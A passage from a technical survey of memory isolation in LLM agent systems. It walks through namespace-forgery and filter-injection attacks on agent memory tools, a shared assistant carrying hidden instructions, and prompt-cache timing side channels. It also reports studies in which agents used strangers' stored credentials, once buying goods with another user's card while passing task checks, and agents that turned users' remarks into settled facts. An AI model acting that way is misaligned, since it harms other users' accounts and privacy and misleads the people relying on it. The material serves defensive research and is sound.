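The last layer checks that the caller is entitled to the namespace. Lin and colleagues express this as a rule that they call principal-scoped retrieval, where a principal is the person or agent on whose behalf a request arrives. For every query q and principal π, the retrieval step R must satisfy

R(q, π, M_t) ⊆ {m ∈ M_t : π ∈ scope(m)}

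where scope(m) is the set of principals currently allowed to see record m. In words, a search may return fewer records than the caller is entitled to, but never one outside that set. The word "currently" matters when people change jobs. Lin and colleagues propose testing a project assistant on three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and then regains it. A label that the service writes once and never revises would give the wrong answer in the middle case.

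This rule covers only individual records. If consolidation has merged notes about Maria with notes about another customer, the summary needs its own check against every record that went into it. Writes, edits and deletions also need checks, because a rule about reading does not stop anyone from planting a record.

### When the model chooses the namespace

Strands Agents is AWS's open-source kit for building agents. An accompanying package supplies ready-made tools, three of which store memories, in MongoDB, Elasticsearch or Mem0. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-19111* (6 August 2026) explained that only the namespace separated tenants in these tools, and that the language model could set it.

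A tool comes with a schema, which lists the fields the model fills in when it calls the tool. For a memory search, the model has to supply the search text. In the affected versions, it could also supply the namespace.

Suppose a bookkeeping service runs one agent for hundreds of small businesses, and the manufacturer from the earlier examples is among them. Its memories carry the label "manufacturer". An attack would go as follows:

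1. A user at another business logs in with a genuine account.
2. The user words a request so that the model puts "manufacturer" in the namespace field of its tool call.
3. The tool accepts the label, because it is a valid one, and searches the manufacturer's records.
4. The store returns them, and the agent can show them to the user.

The same method works for changing, deleting or adding memories. The attacker could store a note that the packaging supplier has a new bank account, and the manufacturer's agent would find it among its own records when the next invoice arrived. The attacker must know or guess the label, which is easy if labels are company names or customer numbers.

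The difference between an unsafe check and a safe one can be a single argument:

```
# The namespace comes from the model's output
search(text = call.text, namespace = call.namespace)

# The namespace comes from the authenticated request
search(text = call.text, namespace = tenant_of(request.login))
```

Here `call` holds the fields that the model filled in, and `request` holds the login that the application verified before the model received any input. The second line limits the search to the caller's records, however often a manipulated model tries to retrieve the manufacturer's. The protection no longer depends on how well the model resists manipulation, and it also works when the model confuses two customers.

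If an agent may also read a shared namespace, the model can still fill in the namespace field, but ordinary software must check its choice against a list derived from the login and reject any namespace not on the list.

Callahan (2026) reports in *AWS Strands Agents Tools Received Four CVEs in 23 Days* that the affected tools checked the form of the namespace but not whether the caller was allowed to use it. According to Callahan, the repaired version sets the namespace when the application builds the tool and removes the field from the schema. AWS says in its bulletin only that version 0.8.3 addresses the issue, so this account of the repair comes from a single article in a little-known outlet. If it is right, the application also has to build the tool separately for each customer, because an application that builds one agent at startup and uses it for everybody would put all its customers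 in one namespace. AWS advises anyone who can't upgrade to use the tools only in deployments where every request belongs to one fixed namespace, which avoids this problem.

In their standalone form, two of the tools had a related weakness that let the model set the database's connection details, so a crafted request could point the agent's memory at an attacker's server. Three weeks earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) had disclosed a similar flaw that could make the Elasticsearch tool send the operator's access key to such a server. An attacker with that key may not need to forge a namespace. Callahan traces these flaws and two others in the same package to one design error, letting the model set fields that controlled security.

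AWS does not mention any exploitation of CVE-2026-19111. OpenCVE's *Insecure direct object reference in Strands Agents Tools memory tool namespace isolation* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed exploitation as "none" on 7 August, but that is little reassurance only one day after disclosure. The entry's severity score is 8.1 out of 10, because an attacker needs only an ordinary account and the victim does not have to do anything.

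### When an identifier becomes part of the query

In the Strands tools, the filter worked correctly but used the wrong label. A filter can also fail when a user's input changes the filter itself.

Spring AI is a framework for adding AI features to Java applications. Its VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor component finds earlier messages relevant to the current one and adds them to the context window. To stay within one conversation, it searches the store with a filter equivalent to "the conversation identifier equals 4821". Some applications let the user's browser supply that identifier and pass it on unchanged. *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026), Spring's 27 April advisory on CVE-2026-40966, warns that an attacker could send an identifier containing filter logic. The store would then treat part of the identifier as an instruction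 about which records to return, and would return messages from other people's conversations, including any passwords or keys in them.

Web developers have dealt with this kind of error for decades as SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. The long-standing fix is to treat the identifier only as a value to compare, never as part of the command. Spring fixed the component in versions 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 and considers no further steps necessary. Its advisory credits a responsible report and mentions no attacks. The upgrade stops identifiers from changing the command, but an application that accepts identifiers from users should still check that each conversation belongs to the user requesting it.

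LangGraph, another framework for building agents, had nearly the same defect in a component that saves checkpoints, the stored state an agent uses to resume a task. According to Vulners' *LangGraph has NoSQL parameter injection in MongoDBSaver*, the component did not check that identifiers were plain values, so an attacker could supply a database operator instead. A checkpoint can hold more than a memory does, including tool results and half-finished work.

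### When a stranger's agent gets the login

Taking the namespace from the authenticated request is safe only if the request comes from the account's owner. After someone signs in, the browser holds a session token, a secret that it sends with each request in place of the password. The service treats anyone who has the token as that user, so every check on the caller's identity will pass.

The Hacker News' *Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* (2026) reported such a case in July. The flaw affected Writer, a platform on which companies build and run agents. Agent previews could leak session tokens from one tenant to another, and the attack took one click by the victim. The security firm Sand Security, which named the flaw WriteOut, said that an outsider with no access could take control of any organisation on the platform. An attacker with a stolen session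 would not need to get around any namespace, because the service would return the victim's records in the normal way. Writer had patched the flaw by the time of the report. Sand Security's account is not evidence that anyone exploited it.

An attacker can also have an agent use a victim's login instead of stealing it. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration*, an attacker could share a BigQuery Canvas, a document in Google's data warehouse, with someone at another company and attach an assistant that had hidden instructions. When the recipient sent the assistant any message, even a greeting, the assistant fetched private data from the recipient's projects into the shared session. Leaving without saving did not reliably protect the data, because the attacker could try to save at the same time, and the server kept the data even though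 the attacker's screen reported that the save had failed.

The stored copy therefore held data that neither person's screen showed as saved. Tenable reported this to Google in December 2025, and Google added a warning for users in March 2026. Tenable lists no other change, and the warning leaves the recipient to judge whether a shared assistant is trustworthy. Tenable does not report any use of the flaw by attackers.

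### Agents inside one organisation

Some failures stay within a single tenant, where the services usually have fewer barriers. The data-security company Varonis found one in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building chatbots, and named it Rogue Agent. Agents in the same project shared an environment for running code, so the leak was between those agents. The default permissions in AgentCore's starter toolkit, described earlier, left a similar gap in the isolation between agents in one AWS account.

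*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how well a memory service kept agents within one tenant apart. Of its 192 probes, 164 requested records outside an agent's permitted scope and 28 requested records inside it. When the requests used a tenant-wide key and named records by their identifiers, the service returned all 164 out-of-scope records. A tenant-wide key is supposed to allow this access, so giving one to every agent removes the boundaries between them.

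More worryingly, searches that should have been limited to one agent's scope leaked in 44% of 164 out-of-scope probes. They also missed the record in 14% of 28 permitted probes. A separate test found no leaks between groups of agents in 80 probes, but that result is still compatible with a true leak rate of nearly 5%.

### Pooled retrieval

Even without a defect of this kind, a service may return the wrong person's records because it never separated them. If a company indexes all its users' memories together, a similarity search returns the records closest in meaning, regardless of whose they are. When Maria complains about being charged twice, the closest record may well be another customer's complaint about a double charge, including that customer's name and account number.

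Lin and colleagues summarise an experiment called MemLeak (Mudgal and colleagues, 2026), which traced leaks between synthetic users to pooled retrieval. Any one of three repairs could block this path:

- Partitioning gives each user a separate store, so a search cannot reach anyone else's records.
- Filtering by owner keeps one store and adds the owner as a condition in every search. This is Mem0's approach, and the Strands and Spring defects show how it can fail.
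- Checking the results compares the owner of each retrieved record with the caller before the model sees it. This would catch a mistake in an earlier filter, provided the owner's name on the record is right.

If the service checks who owns the records only after the search, it may be left with few it can use. The search returns a fixed number of records, and most of them may belong to other people and have to be removed. An experiment described below shows how severe this problem can be.

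When users deliberately share a memory, they can also extract records from it by querying it. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called ADAM, which uses each answer to choose the next question. They count an attack as successful if it recovers at least one record the attacker had not seen, so an attacker could have a high success rate while obtaining little of the store. Another method tests whether the store contains a record the attacker already knows. Confirming this can itself be harmful, for example if the store belongs to a clinic.

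### The figure of 57 to 71%

A post on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, attributes a "57-71% cross-user memory contamination rate" to a Mem0 survey of eight agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Bedrock AgentCore. Taken literally, that figure would mean that most memories in leading products leak between users.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the same range, but it tested none of those products. It instead measured what happens when an agent that serves a whole team from one shared memory applies one person's instruction to everybody. The later user may learn nothing private but gets a wrong answer.

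In one example, a hospital employee asks a database agent for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that, for a dashboard, microbiology cultures should count as lab tests too. The agent answers correctly and saves the question with the code it wrote. A colleague then asks for the five most frequent lab tests without that condition. The agent finds the saved example, reuses the code and returns the wrong list.

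The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject and ran every pair three times using GPT-4o. Two of the data sets were hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, which an agent with a shared memory bank queried. The third was a simulated Slack workspace in which the agent saw everyone's earlier conversations. The researchers kept only later tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention, then counted how often the output changed with it.

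Between 57 and 71% of runs went wrong when the shared store already held a convention likely to cause an error and a related request followed. The experiment did not measure how often that combination arises in a real team, and it had at most 34 × 3 × 3 = 306 pairs of runs. The results are good evidence that the agent rarely noticed that a saved convention was somebody else's.

The table shows these rates, then the rates when a language model rewrote each interaction before storage to remove personal preferences and local rules.

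| What the convention changed | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → near zero |
| How results are rounded, filtered or grouped | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → near zero |
| The steps of the task | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → near zero |
| All types | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Rewriting worked for Slack because the shared state was conversation, so removing the sentence that stated a convention removed the convention. The hospital agent also stored the code it had written, so when the rewriter removed the remark about microbiology cultures, the saved query still counted them. Conventions about the steps of a task were hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program rather than a single line.

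On eICU, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question. On MIMIC-III, whose database is more complicated, 41% of the failures produced no answer because the borrowed code stopped working. The eICU agent was therefore more dangerous because it was better at running the borrowed code. Yang and colleagues suggest recording which user and task each stored item came from, and writing fresh code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code.

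### Passwords without owners

Sharing memory is most dangerous when the stored item is a password or token, since the agent can then act as someone else. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, a study from October, separate three events. Another user's credential reaches the agent's context window (exposure, E), the agent acts in that user's account (behaviour, B), and the account changes (state, S). Then

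P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B)

This calculation works like the one for poisoning, which multiplies the write, retrieval and use rates. It holds if an agent can enter a stranger's account only with a credential from the agent's memory, and if an account changes only through its owner's login. The second assumption fails in systems where people can edit each other's data.

The tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The researchers put all 763 successful logins from the users' histories into one shared memory and retrieved five notes for each task. For 85% of the apps that a task required, the notes included another user's credential. Across 54 combinations of search method, query, note style and number of notes, this figure ranged from 29% to nearly 100%. Only partitioning the store by user removed the exposure.

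Yet the agents seldom used the logins they had been shown. DeepSeek's model acted in a stranger's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Measuring exposure alone would greatly overstate the harm from the shared store.

The researchers then set up the conditions in which they expected misuse. They replaced the user's own credential for one app with a single valid credential belonging to another user. Each figure below is the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other user's account.

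| How memory words the credentials | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| The same, with the owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, with the tag and a warning that some sessions served other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
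| A note about an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| The same note, with the owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In DeepSeek's runs with the ownerless record, exposure was certain. The model misused the credential in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other user's account in 10 of the 35, or 29%. Across the seven models, the number of runs that changed the account ranged from 4 to 15 out of 35. These counts leave out harm from reading another user's data, such as opening a stranger's mailbox, which was the usual result in Gmail.

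Agents used the ownerless record partly because it appeared under a heading about "my previous sessions", so using it was arguably following instructions. So and colleagues say they chose this high-risk arrangement to study the effect of wording, not to estimate how often agents misuse credentials in practice. When they put the user's own credential back beside the stranger's, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to 0 for Sonnet.

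The wording of the memory mattered more than instructions about how to use it. Telling the agent to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the requester reduced misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek but only from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. Naming the credential's owner in the note almost eliminated misuse for both. The comparison also held when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents were not just matching a name to a username. However, agents with these notes completed 3 to 5 fewer tasks per model when the memory contained only the right credentials.

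A standard test of task success could miss the problem. In 29 runs, the agent used another user's login and still passed AppWorld's official check. In one of them, DeepSeek's model bought earbuds with the other user's saved card, even though a tag named the owner, and passed all nine tests.

In the same study, a filter applied after the search kept only notes attributed to the requester. It reduced DeepSeek's misuse from 35 of 60 runs to none, but left the agent with no notes in 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks because nearly everything the search returned belonged to others. Inferring missing owners afterwards is also unreliable. A language model given the full list of users identified the owner of 69% of the unlabelled notes, but of none in which the username was a phone number.

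Naming the owner helps only if the name is right. When the researchers labelled the stranger's credential as the requester's, DeepSeek used it in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19 when the record was written as a note. When the record began with the owner's name, those counts rose to 32 and 30. A memory writer that guesses the owner from the conversation could make the same mistake, so the service has to take the name from the authenticated session, as with the namespace in the Strands tools. So and colleagues recommend doing this in addition to separating the stores, which keeps the agent from seeing a stranger's password at all.

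## What can shared prompt caches reveal about other users?

When customers share a prompt cache, one can infer from the speed of a reply that another has just sent the same text, although the cache contains no records that they can read.

### How a lookup works

A language model processes its whole input before it produces the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply. For each input token, it computes numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the text before it, so two requests with the same opening produce the same numbers for that opening, and a service that has cached them can skip recomputing them. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the time saved for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 processor. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the reply began after 150 milliseconds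 without the cache and after 33 milliseconds with it.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, divides the text into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and gives each block a key:

k_1 = H(block 1)

k_j = H(k_{j-1}, block j)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that practically no other input shares. Because each key includes the previous one, k_j identifies all the text up to the end of block j. When a request arrives, the service computes its keys in order and reuses stored blocks until it reaches a key it does not have. If two prompts first differ at token 1,990, they share 124 blocks. If they differ at token 5, they share none, even if all the later text is identical.

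The formula doesn't include the sender, so requests with the same opening match the same blocks even when they come from different customers. SGLang, another program for running models, stores openings in a tree and can match them token by token.

### What a fast reply gives away

Suppose the manufacturer's lawyer pastes a confidential draft contract of about 2,000 tokens into an assistant, and the service shares one cache among all its customers. A rival has what may be a copy of the draft and wants to know whether it is genuine, so it sends the same text from its own account. The reply begins after about 150 milliseconds if nobody has sent that text recently, so if it begins after 33 milliseconds, somebody probably has. The rival does not learn who sent the draft, what the lawyer asked about it or what the model answered.

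The timing signal is much weaker when the rival already knows the opening of the prompt and wants to test only the next few words. Addagada's timings come to roughly 0.055 milliseconds per token, or about one millisecond for a block of 16, and ordinary variation in network speed can hide a difference that small.

Discovering unknown text is also far harder than confirming a guess. A block matches only if all 16 tokens are right, and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But many business prompts are standard forms in which only one field varies. An eight-digit account number has at most 10⁸ possible values, and Addagada points out that checking a particular one takes a single request. Large blocks therefore protect free text much better than they protect forms.

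Isolation defects that let a customer read another's stored records give the attacker new text and may let them change the records. With this leak, the attacker can only get a yes or no answer to a guess, the answer can be wrong, and the evidence disappears when the service discards the cached text. The attacker also can't plant anything in the victim's memory this way. However, checking who owns each record does not prevent the leak, because the attacker never requests a record. The leak also affects stateless APIs. In a stateful runtime, it can extend to long-term memory, because a retrieved memory becomes part of the text the model processes and so may enter the cache.

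### Recovering prompts in the laboratory

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) showed that a shared cache can reveal whole prompts under favourable conditions. The attack relies on the order in which replies come back. When requests are waiting, SGLang's default scheduler first serves those that match the most cached text, so a single matching token can change that order. An ordinary user can see this change, even though the time difference from one token is too small to measure reliably.

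Wu and colleagues ran Llama2-13B on a single A100 processor with 80 GB of memory and simulated the other users. On average, they fully or partly recovered 99% of users' entries when they knew the surrounding template, 98% of templates when they knew the entry, and 95% of prompts when they knew neither. In the hardest case, 180 irregularly written prompts from an online marketplace, they recovered 56 completely and 102 in part without prior knowledge.

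An attacker without prior knowledge needed on average about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses to recover a prompt, depending on its type, not counting the filler requests the attack also needed. With a known template for a health plan, the attacker could recover a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

These success rates come from tests with only one simulated user sending prompts. In a separate test with more users, the length of recovered text held steady up to about 200 users and then fell sharply, because new requests pushed older text out of memory. Each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second, a light load for a commercial service.

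Wu and colleagues did not try the attack on a public cloud, where a request may go to a different machine from the one that holds the victim's cached text. They note that some serving systems already send requests to wherever matching text is stored, which would remove this obstacle. The researchers reported the problem to ByteDance, which acknowledged it, and were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

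### An audit of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested real services from 17 providers in September and October 2024, using only their own text. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers compared response times for the second prompt with those for entirely new prompts, taking 250 measurements of each kind. They reported caching only if chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 million tests, and used a stricter threshold when running several tests on one service.

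"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated users. The seven were Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared their caches only within an organisation, as both companies had documented.

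For most services, response times identified cached prompts with an average precision of around 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Precision fell towards 0.5 as prompts got shorter. At four of the seven providers, Gu and colleagues detected cache sharing only after the first account had sent its prompt 5 or 25 times, so a prompt sent only once would have been harder to detect there.

They also tried to work out unknown prompts piece by piece but could not in practice. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own request puts the guessed text in the cache. They do not claim such attacks are impossible.

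Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before publication.

This audit could miss a provider's cache. DeepSeek documented one, and its responses included the number of tokens read from it, but Gu and colleagues found no measurable difference in speed. The results are also out of date. They found no caching at Amazon Bedrock, which by 2026 was advertising a discount on cached input.

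### Busy servers

*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, September 2026) measured how reliable the timing signal remains when other people are using the same server. The study used a live vLLM server with real traffic and added simulated users. It expresses the signal as an effect size, the average time saved by the cache divided by the normal variation in response times.

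The effect size was 0.78 with no simulated users and 0.21 with two. The average was lower still with four and eight, but those further declines were too small to distinguish from chance. The cache still worked under load, but the variation in waiting times became large compared with the time it saved.

A second set of 120 runs varied how much of the time other requests overlapped with the measurement. Abu Bakar reports that a randomly chosen cached request had a 65% chance of looking faster than an uncached one with no simulated traffic, 53% when simulated requests overlapped about 61% of the time, and 57% when they overlapped almost constantly. Guessing would give 50%. Uneven traffic seemed to disturb the signal more than steady traffic. An attacker who repeated the test nine times and took the majority answer would be right about 90% of the time with no simulated traffic and 56% of the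 time with 61% overlap. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which favors the attacker given the problem of repeated measurements that Gu and colleagues describe.

The earlier and newer figures measure different things. Wu and colleagues used the order of replies on SGLang, while Abu Bakar timed individual replies, mostly on vLLM. Noise that hides a delay of a few milliseconds need not change the order in which a scheduler serves its queue, and Abu Bakar's two small trials on SGLang were inconclusive. The new study therefore casts more doubt on timing attacks than on the ordering attack by Wu and colleagues, though that attack is also limited once memory fills up.

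The commercial audit shows that a timing signal can be detected under real traffic, at least with long prompts and hundreds of measurements. That is enough to establish that a cache is shared, but not to read another user's prompt. None of these studies recovered an unknown prompt from another customer of a commercial service.

A positive result is also more reliable when the attacker's guess was already likely to be right. Abu Bakar cites an earlier attack whose test recognised 99% of cached text and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of uncached text. If one in a thousand of the attacker's guesses is right, only about a quarter of that test's positive results would be correct. The rival with a leaked contract starts with a much better guess, so a single positive result would be far more likely to be correct.

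Abu Bakar stresses that heavy traffic is not a defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. The effect size without simulated users ranged from 1.13 in one experiment to 0.25 in another, even on the same server.

### Who shares a cache, and for how long

The table combines the sharing rules that Gu and colleagues found in providers' documentation in 2024 with the cache lifetimes listed in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

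| Provider | Who shares a cache | How long cached text lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organisation | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Anthropic | Users in the same organisation | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek | Nobody; each user has a separate cache | Hours to days |
| Google (Gemini) | Not listed | 1 hour by default |

Providers may have changed these terms since, and the lists cover ordinary model APIs, not agent runtimes. If a cache lasts five minutes, a fast reply shows that someone sent the text very recently. A cache that lasts for days gives the attacker far more time to test a guess.

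Limiting cache sharing to one organisation does not separate that organisation's own customers. If the software company that runs Maria's support agent uses one account with its provider, all its customers' conversations may share a cache. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company can create separate organisations for groups that should not learn about each other, but this is impractical for thousands of customers. Resellers can create the same problem on a larger scale. *KeyPooling*, a study listed in Promptfoo's vulnerability database, observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations that the researchers had deliberately set up to pool customers.

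### What the defences cost

| Defence | What customers still share | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cache for each customer | Nothing | Replies begin 2–9% later on a 13-billion-parameter model, 8–39% later on a 70-billion one and about 45% later on a 14-billion one |
| A customer's secret in the first key | Nothing | About 1.3 microseconds per request, plus the lost sharing |
| A customer's secret added where private text begins | A common opening | An estimated 7% of the time the cache saves, with a 2,000-token common opening |
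| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | Text that a classifier has cleared | A 12% delay to the start of replies on one large model, compared with 50% before |
| Delayed replies (Mirage) | Everything, but some replies wait | Slower replies for text that may be under attack |

Separate caches remove the leak between customers completely, but the service has to process and store the same text again for each one. Chu and colleagues measured the resulting delay on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, and Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured it on the 14-billion one at moderate load. Smaller models slowed more in their tests as load rose, with replies taking several times as long to begin.

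Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, because strangers rarely send long prompts with the same opening. That depends on the workload. In one set of conversations that Chu and colleagues examined, 7% of the cached computation was reusable within a user and 25% between users. In another set, of many-turn conversations, the figures were 31% and 9%. An agent in a stateful runtime resembles the second case, since each step begins with the history of earlier steps. Separate caches should therefore lose less reuse there than for short, unrelated questions, although customers would no longer share cached computation for the standard instructions that a provider puts at the start of every prompt.

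Binding keys to customers achieves the same separation inside one store. The service derives a secret value for each customer and includes it in k_1. Because the keys are chained, this changes every later key too, so another customer who sends identical text gets different keys and finds no match. vLLM already offers this option. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, where attack success fell from 100% to zero, but acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The case for the defence therefore rests on the hash function.

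Addagada also proposes adding the secret only where private text begins, so that customers can still share the cache for a common opening. The 7% cost is an extrapolation, and it rises to about 37% if the common opening is 1,500 tokens long and the rest is private. The service must also choose the right boundary, because a company's instructions to its agent belong on the private side if they are confidential.

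Chu and colleagues' SafeKV system treats all new text as private until background checks clear it for sharing. Simple rules look for items such as phone numbers, a small model checks less obvious cases, and a larger model handles the uncertain ones. If other users' access to a shared item starts to look like an attack, the system makes the item private again. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. The delays in the table come from Abu Bakar's summary of their results, which also reports that SafeKV stops more than 94% of attacks on average. Yan and Zhang object that one mistake by the classifier exposes the sensitive text completely, and that people who legitimately reuse sensitive text get no benefit from sharing.

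Mirage, published in November 2026, lets customers share the whole cache and hides the difference in speed. Delaying every fast reply would remove the speedup that users notice, so Mirage counts the different continuations people have tried after the same sensitive opening. Once there are too many, it delays the whole reply to resemble an uncached one, and the processor does other work in the meantime. Yan and Zhang report up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches, and say that three published attacks did little better than guessing against Mirage on three families of models.

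This approach relies on the attacker needing many guesses. Yan and Zhang do not claim to hide the results of the first few, and a few guesses are enough to confirm one account number or one leaked contract. Separate caches and customer-bound keys protect against this too.

Customers who can't change how a provider runs its cache can sometimes isolate their cached prompts by starting every prompt with the same long, secret random string. Other customers' requests would then match no more than the first few tokens, while the customer's own requests would still match each other. In a hosted runtime, this works only if the provider lets the customer control the start of the prompt.

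## How can stored state make an agent less safe when nobody attacks it?

Memory can mislead an agent even when everyone who contributes to it is honest. In *No Attacker Needed*, one colleague's reasonable convention led an agent to give another colleague wrong answers because the two shared a memory store. A memory that serves only one person can fail too.

### How a remark becomes a settled fact

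*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent that throwing things away is never right and asks for a keep-everything method of tidying. The agent records this preference in its user profile. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the agent tells the client to catalogue every item. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user when it should not. Mao and colleagues call this version persistent sycophancy because the saved note carries the agreement into later sessions.

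They measured it with PASB, a benchmark of 1,600 tasks. They ran it with sixteen models on HERMES and OpenClaw, the two agent programs that MPBench also used. In each task, the user makes a doubtful claim during a five-message conversation. The researchers then delete the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new session, so only the agent's own notes can carry the claim forward. A judge model checks the answers for four faults: siding with the claim, reasoning from it, treating it as fact and stretching it beyond its original scope. The failure rate is the share of runs with a given fault in at least one answer, averaged over the four faults.

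| Runs | Failure rate with the claim saved | Failure rate with no saved note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 68.1% | 35.6% | 32.5 points |
| Older models in four families | 75.9% | 47.3% | 28.6 points |
| Newest models in the same families | 40.8% | 16.8% | 24.0 points |
| Later questions on a different subject | 43.4% | 17.8% | 25.6 points |

The rate without a note is well above zero because a model can side with a claim it has never seen. The difference between the columns may also exaggerate the effect of the note. An agent is more likely to save a claim it has accepted, and a model that finds a claim persuasive in one session may find it persuasive again in the next. The difference fell to 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and to 25.3 points within the same combination of model and program.

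Changing the note gives better evidence that it matters. With the model MiniMax-M3, the researchers added two messages in which the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. The failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.9% on HERMES and from 36.5% to 30.9% on OpenClaw, roughly the rate in runs that had saved nothing. When the user took the claim back in conversation without mentioning the note, the improvement was about half as large. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the two messages, so deletion can't explain the whole improvement. The agent may have reworded the notes or relied on them less.

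The rewording often happens when the agent first writes the note. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a stable preference or a background fact. In 25% of runs, it left out that the claim came from the user. OpenClaw recorded one user's opinion as part of the user's "background and philosophy", while HERMES kept it as a one-line note about the user.

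Newer models are much less prone to this. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs on HERMES, and its successor GPT-6 Sol failed in 15%. Mao and colleagues stress that a saved claim multiplies the newer models' failure rate by 2.4, compared with 1.6 for the older models. But the absolute difference shrank slightly, from 28.6 points to 24.0. The ratio rose because the failure rate without a note fell by a larger proportion than the rate with one. The exact rates also depend on the judge, which came within one point of a human rater on 88% of answers, but a one-point difference on its five-point scale can turn a pass into a failure.

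### The order of experiences

Even if every record is accurate, the result can depend on the order in which the agent learned things. With the update rule U from the start of this report, and two sessions a and b, the store after a and then b is

U(U(M_0, a), b)

which need not equal U(U(M_0, b), a). Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays nine invoices promptly without trouble, and on a tenth it checks with the supplier and catches a wrong account number. If the tenth comes last, the agent may record that it should check account details. If it comes first, nine smooth payments may later replace that lesson with "pay promptly".

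Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, isolated this effect by giving an agent the same experiences in different orders and updating its memory by the same procedure each time. They counted only questions that the agent had handled properly both with no memory and with a memory built in a reference order, so any change for the worse came from the memory. With an order designed to cause harm, six models switched to the undesirable behaviour in 37% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 95% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) of multiple-choice cases.

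An agent that nobody is attacking meets its experiences in whatever order they happen, so random orders are the more relevant test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the proper behaviour in 77.5% of cases with random orders, compared with 42.1% with the harmful order. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 83.5% and 62.4%. Random ordering alone changed the behaviour in about one case in five. This probably overestimates the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers built every case around two competing behaviours and chose the questions on which the reference order had worked. Pan and colleagues say they measure susceptibility, not how often such failures occur in deployment.

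Dropping experiences had a larger effect than reordering them. DeepSeek's model behaved properly in 96% of cases when it built its memory from all the available experiences, but in only 29% when it used a subset chosen to mislead it. A memory with limited space has to drop some experiences, although it would rarely be left with the most misleading subset.

### Permissions that nobody gave

An agent can also treat a record of what someone said as permission to act on it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. For example, a memory writer could store "The user lives in Seattle" whether that came from the user or from a third party's report, but only the user's own statement should let the agent change the address on the account.

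Zhan and colleagues' benchmark contains 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair have the same claim and the same later task, but in one the user makes the claim, while in the other it comes only from a tool, an outsider or the assistant. They combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of which were adapted from real systems such as Mem0 and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model writing the memories gave at least one claim more authority than its source allowed.

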